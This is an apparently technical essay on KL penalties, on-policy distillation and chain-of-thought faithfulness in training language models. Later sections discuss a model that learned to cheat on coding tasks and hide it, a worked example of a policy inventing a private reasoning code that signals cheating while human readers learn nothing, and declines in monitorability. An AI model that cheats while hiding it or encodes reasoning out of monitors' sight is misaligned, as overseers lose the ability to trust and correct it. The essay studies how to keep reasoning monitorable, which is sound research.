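On-policy distillation is a good test of how much the reference model's knowledge matters. A student model writes its own responses, a teacher model supplies its probability for each token, and training reduces the reverse KL divergence of the student from the teacher. As Lambert points out, the mathematics is the same as for the KL penalty, with a different target. Training needs no other reward. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) shows that the method amounts to reinforcement learning with this reward for each token:

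reward = ln π_teacher(token) − ln π_student(token)

If the student writes the false squaring step with probability 0.3 and the teacher would write it with probability 0.001, the step's total reward is −5.7.

On-policy distillation can improve a model's mathematics considerably. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* replicates a finding from the developers of Qwen3 that the method can match reinforcement learning on reasoning benchmarks with a fraction of the compute. McKay, in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models*, reports a score of 70% on AIME 2024 after 1,800 GPU-hours, compared with 17,920 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning. The accuracy and the hours may come from different experiments, so the tenfold reduction in compute is only a rough estimate.

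The same objective can also transfer little more than style. LMSYS (2026) tried self-distillation on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with a teacher that reasoned more briefly. The student received no reward for solving tasks. Its reasoning became shorter, and its performance stayed about the same.

What the divergence supervises therefore depends on what the teacher can do that the student can't. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that distillation works only if the teacher offers capabilities that the student's training didn't already cover. The usual reference model can't meet that condition, because it is a copy of the policy from before training. A penalty toward it can help the policy keep good steps it could already produce, but can't help it learn better ones. This may be why GLM-5's developers could drop the KL penalty toward a reference model and still use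 on-policy distillation.

Even a strong teacher supervises steps unevenly, because its probabilities depend on what the student has already written. Once the student has written x + 9 = x² + 9, the teacher gives a high probability to the natural next line, x² = x, although a human marker would count everything based on the false equation as unsound. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* argues that the teacher's supervision becomes less reliable further into the student's text. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) likewise treats the teacher's scores as a reward whose reliability researchers have to check on the student's text.

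### When a log-ratio does measure the quality of a step

In one line of research, the log-ratio between two models does say something about how good each step is. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) describes a reward model that learns only whether whole solutions are right or wrong. Its score for a solution is, up to a constant factor, a log-ratio:

score(y) = ln π(y)/π_ref(y)

Here π is the model being trained to judge solutions. The log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so the same training yields a score for each step without step labels.

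Suppose the reference model opens a solution with step A or step B equally often. It goes on to the right answer 80% of the time after A and 20% of the time after B. Training then makes every correct solution nine times as likely, relative to the wrong ones, as it was before. The weights for the two openings are

A: 0.5 × (0.8 × 9 + 0.2) = 3.7

B: 0.5 × (0.2 × 9 + 0.8) = 1.3

so the trained model opens with A 74% of the time and with B 26%. The log-ratio is ln(0.74/0.5) = 0.39 for A and ln(0.26/0.5) = −0.65 for B. The better step scores higher, even though the reference model gave both the same probability.

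A KL penalty uses the same log-ratios with the opposite sign. If π were a policy in training, the penalty would count 0.39 nats against it for choosing A and 0.65 nats in its favour for choosing B. The log-ratio contains information about quality only because one of the two models learned from outcomes, and the penalty pulls the policy back toward the model that did not. The preference for the better step comes from the outcome reward, which can easily outweigh this pull.

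*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* reports that reward models of this kind beat the baselines on MATH, a set of competition problems, and that adding labels for individual steps brought no further improvement. However, the score estimates how likely a partial solution is to end in the right answer, which *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) distinguishes from whether the step is correct. The false squaring step led to the right answer, x = 0, so a reward model trained on outcomes could well give it a high score.

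### Long stretches of writing and short decisions

The penalty may also fall unevenly on different parts of the reasoning. In *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide a response into attempts, where the model writes out some working and a candidate answer, and decisions, where it chooses whether to stop or try again. An attempt of L tokens contributes L terms to the summed penalty, while a decision contributes one. Zhao and colleagues assume that attempts are typically 100 to 500 tokens long, which makes the imbalance about a hundredfold.

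Suppose slight changes in wording have moved the policy away from the reference model by an average of 0.02 nats per token, or 6 nats over a 300-token attempt. Suppose the policy also now tries again after 90% of its wrong answers, up from 10%. Each decision to try again adds ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2 nats. The slight changes in wording then add nearly three times as much to the penalty as the drastic change in when the model corrects itself.

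If the analysis holds, a KL penalty does little to stop a model from learning to check its work, which is good news for developers who want to keep the penalty. But the penalty would then mostly supervise the prose between decisions. The policy could adopt a quite different rule for when to trust an answer with little increase in the penalty. That would support the view that the reference model supervises style, since deciding whether to accept a result is a central part of reasoning.

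However, judging by the paper's equations, the penalty constrains decisions more than the summary suggests. When the penalty is in the reward, a decision to try again also incurs the penalty for the attempt that follows, and only a decision to stop avoids this. The argument works better when the penalty is in the loss, where each token is usually penalized only for its own divergence.

The paper's numerical example is also doubtful. In it, a model answers 54 to 7 × 8, tries again, answers 56 and stops. The probability of answering 54 is 0.4256 under the reference model and 0.4013 under the policy, so the log-ratio for that answer is −0.059. The paper multiplies this by an assumed length of 8 tokens, but −0.059 is already the sum of the tokens' log-ratios, so the multiplication counts the same change eight times. The resulting penalty gradient is 0.186 in size for the parameter that controls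 the answers and 0.079 for the one that controls trying again. Removing the multiplication reduces these to about 0.003 and 0.021, which puts more pressure on the decision to try again than on the writing of the answers. Length shifts the pressure toward the writing only if the policy has drifted at many of the tokens, as in the example with 0.02 nats per token.

The experiments don't settle the matter, because every reinforcement learning run used a KL penalty at β = 0.001. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to multiply four-digit numbers by five-digit ones, either by reinforcement learning or by imitating solutions that included corrections. They then tested it on multiplying three-digit numbers by longer and longer ones:

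| Length of the second number | Reinforcement learning | Imitation with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 5 digits | 92% | 94% |
| 6 digits | 90% | 49% |
| 7 digits | 72% | 4% |
| 9 digits | 34% | 0% |

On the harder problems, the model trained by reinforcement learning still tried again after roughly 40% to 60% of its wrong answers, while the other model almost never did. Earlier work cited in the paper similarly found that models that had imitated reflective solutions wrote phrases such as "Let me recheck" fluently, but corrected a wrong answer only 3% to 5% of the time. Such a model would be a poor supervisor of self-correction if used as the reference model, because it would give these phrases a high probability whether or not any checking followed.

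### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

Unused derivations seem to be common after outcome training. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) introduces two measures to detect them and related failures.

The first, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), measures whether the model uses its chain of thought. The software cuts the chain off after each token and makes the model answer immediately. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the probability of the model's final answer at each cut with its probability after the full chain, then averages the results. CIR is zero if the answer is as probable before any reasoning as it is after the full chain.

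The second, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), is about whether a reader could get the answer from the text. The software deletes the answer from the chain of thought and shows the rest to GPT-4o-mini twice, once with the question and once without. The chain scores 1 if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient because a chain can pass with steps missing.

The Stanford team trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises that a program can grade. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. Both scores were close to zero on eight tasks: rotating matrices, manipulating matrices, a task on matrices of zeros and ones, counting bits, bitwise arithmetic, small sudoku grids, futoshiki (a number puzzle with inequality signs) and problems from the game Go. On the sudoku task, the model only restated the rules and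 wrote that it would deduce the missing numbers. On futoshiki, it wrote only that the player needed to find the correct number for each cell. Llama 3.2-3B, trained on the same tasks, ended up answering futoshiki puzzles with "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its instructions.

The model apparently didn't need to reason in words on the tasks with low CIR and SR. Training it to answer directly made it about 5 percentage points more accurate on those tasks, on average, than training it with reasoning. On the tasks where at least one score stayed high, training with reasoning was better by 18 points. Harder problems can also raise the scores. On the hardest level of MATH, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42.

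It isn't clear whether these runs had a KL penalty. The paper says they used GRPO, whose original form includes one, but the training details don't mention the penalty or its coefficient. The team also tried Dr. GRPO, whose published form has no penalty, on five of the tasks and got very similar reasoning. If those runs followed the published recipe, either none of the runs had a penalty or the penalty made little difference. A penalty would have had little effect on the sudoku reasoning anyway, since an instruction-tuned reference model might also restate the rules in plain English.

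Yu and colleagues at Stanford tested two remedies. One was to fine-tune the model on a few worked solutions before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the solutions as if teaching a student, and the model imitated the reasoning but not the final answers. The figures are approximate averages over the eight low-scoring tasks after reinforcement learning:

| Worked solutions | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
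| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the worked solutions and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets. This suggests that the starting model matters more than whether there is an anchor. Tasks that began with higher scores also tended to end with higher scores (the correlation was 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR). The fine-tuned model would be the better reference model for these tasks, because the answer can at least depend on the kind of reasoning it usually produces.

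The other remedy was to add CIR or SR to the outcome reward. Rewarding either one generally raised both, and accuracy stayed close to what ordinary training achieved. The reasoning contained more concrete steps and calculations, though its wording became less varied. Rewarding the link between reasoning and answer did not always make the reasoning valid, however. One response from a model trained with the SR reward described 11111000000 as an alternating pattern, counted ten swaps by each of two methods, and concluded that the answer was −1.

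### Holding the link fixed and leaving the reasoning free

A KL penalty on a whole response is the sum of two parts:

KL(response) = KL(reasoning) + average KL(output given the reasoning)

The first part of the KL penalty keeps the policy's reasoning close to what the reference model would write. The second part keeps the policy's output after a given piece of reasoning close to what the reference model would produce given the same reasoning. Anwar and colleagues, whose method rewards reasoning for being informative about the output, apply only the second part.

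Their full objective is

maximise: the informativeness of the least informative 75% of the reasoning

subject to: average χ²(output given the reasoning) ≤ ε

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the policy from the reference model and ε is a fixed budget. They concentrate on the less informative chains of thought because the average could otherwise rise through chains that were already clear. Training applies the reward for informativeness only to the reasoning tokens. A controller strengthens the constraint when the divergence exceeds the budget and relaxes it when there is room.

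A simpler design would keep the overall mix of outputs close to the reference model's, regardless of the reasoning before them, but this would not prevent a private code. Suppose a model opens its reasoning with "Let me plan this" half the time and "Let me think" the other half. Under the reference model, the program that follows cheats half the time after either phrase, so the phrase doesn't predict cheating. The policy then learns to always cheat after "Let me plan this" and never after "Let me think". The phrase now predicts exactly whether the policy will cheat, so the reward for informativeness rises from zero to ln 2, or 0.69, but a human reader would learn nothing from it. The policy still cheats half the time overall, so a limit on its overall outputs has no effect.

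The conditional constraint does register the change. After "Let me plan this", the probability of cheating has gone from 0.5 to 1, and

χ² = 1²/0.5 + 0²/0.5 − 1 = 1

The value after "Let me think" is also 1, so the average is well above the budget of 0.4 that the researchers used in their programming experiment. The constraint doesn't completely rule out a private code, because the policy could still cheat 82% of the time after one phrase and 18% after the other within that budget. But this would reduce the code's informativeness from 0.69 to about 0.22, so the policy has less to gain from inventing new meanings than from writing reasoning that the reference model already associates with a particular output.

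Anwar and colleagues swapped the models halfway through a response to test whether the meanings had stayed the same. They started from the Qwen model that had learned to cheat on programming problems and hide it. This model solved 12.0% of the problems when it wrote code after its own reasoning, and 47.6% when it wrote code after the newly trained model's reasoning. The new model solved 48.2% after that same reasoning. The old model could therefore act on the new reasoning about as well as the new model could. Tandem training is meant to produce a similar property by having the frozen model continue the text during training.

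This also explains how the behaviour improved. The researchers distinguish revelation, in which a model keeps cheating but discloses it, from replacement, in which it switches to different reasoning that leads to honest work. The swap points mainly to replacement. The constraint allows both because it doesn't limit how often the policy chooses each kind of reasoning.

In another experiment, they trained GPT-OSS-120B to give correct answers with shorter reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, this lowered its monitorability from 3.79 to 3.48 on a scale of 0 to 4 that combines legibility with coverage. Training with the new objective recovered 56% of the loss and kept 80% of the reduction in tokens. On AIME problems, which were not used in training, it recovered 24% of the loss and kept 73% of the reduction. Accuracy on AIME also rose, from 58.8% to 64.2%.

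The evidence that the answers came to depend more on the reasoning is weaker. The researchers measured the share of chains of thought with at least one passage that changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. For the model with shortened reasoning, this share rose from 37.4% to 41.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chains also became longer, which gives them more opportunities to contain such a passage.

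For the equation √(x + 9) = x + 3, the conditional constraint would penalize the terse correct step much less than a KL penalty does. The step's unusual notation would incur no penalty as long as the reference model would also answer 0 after reading it. The unused derivation would score almost nothing for informativeness, because the answer is equally likely after any other reasoning. But the constraint would still not penalize the false squaring step, since the reference model would also get from it to 0, so catching that error requires a supervisor that can check the algebra.
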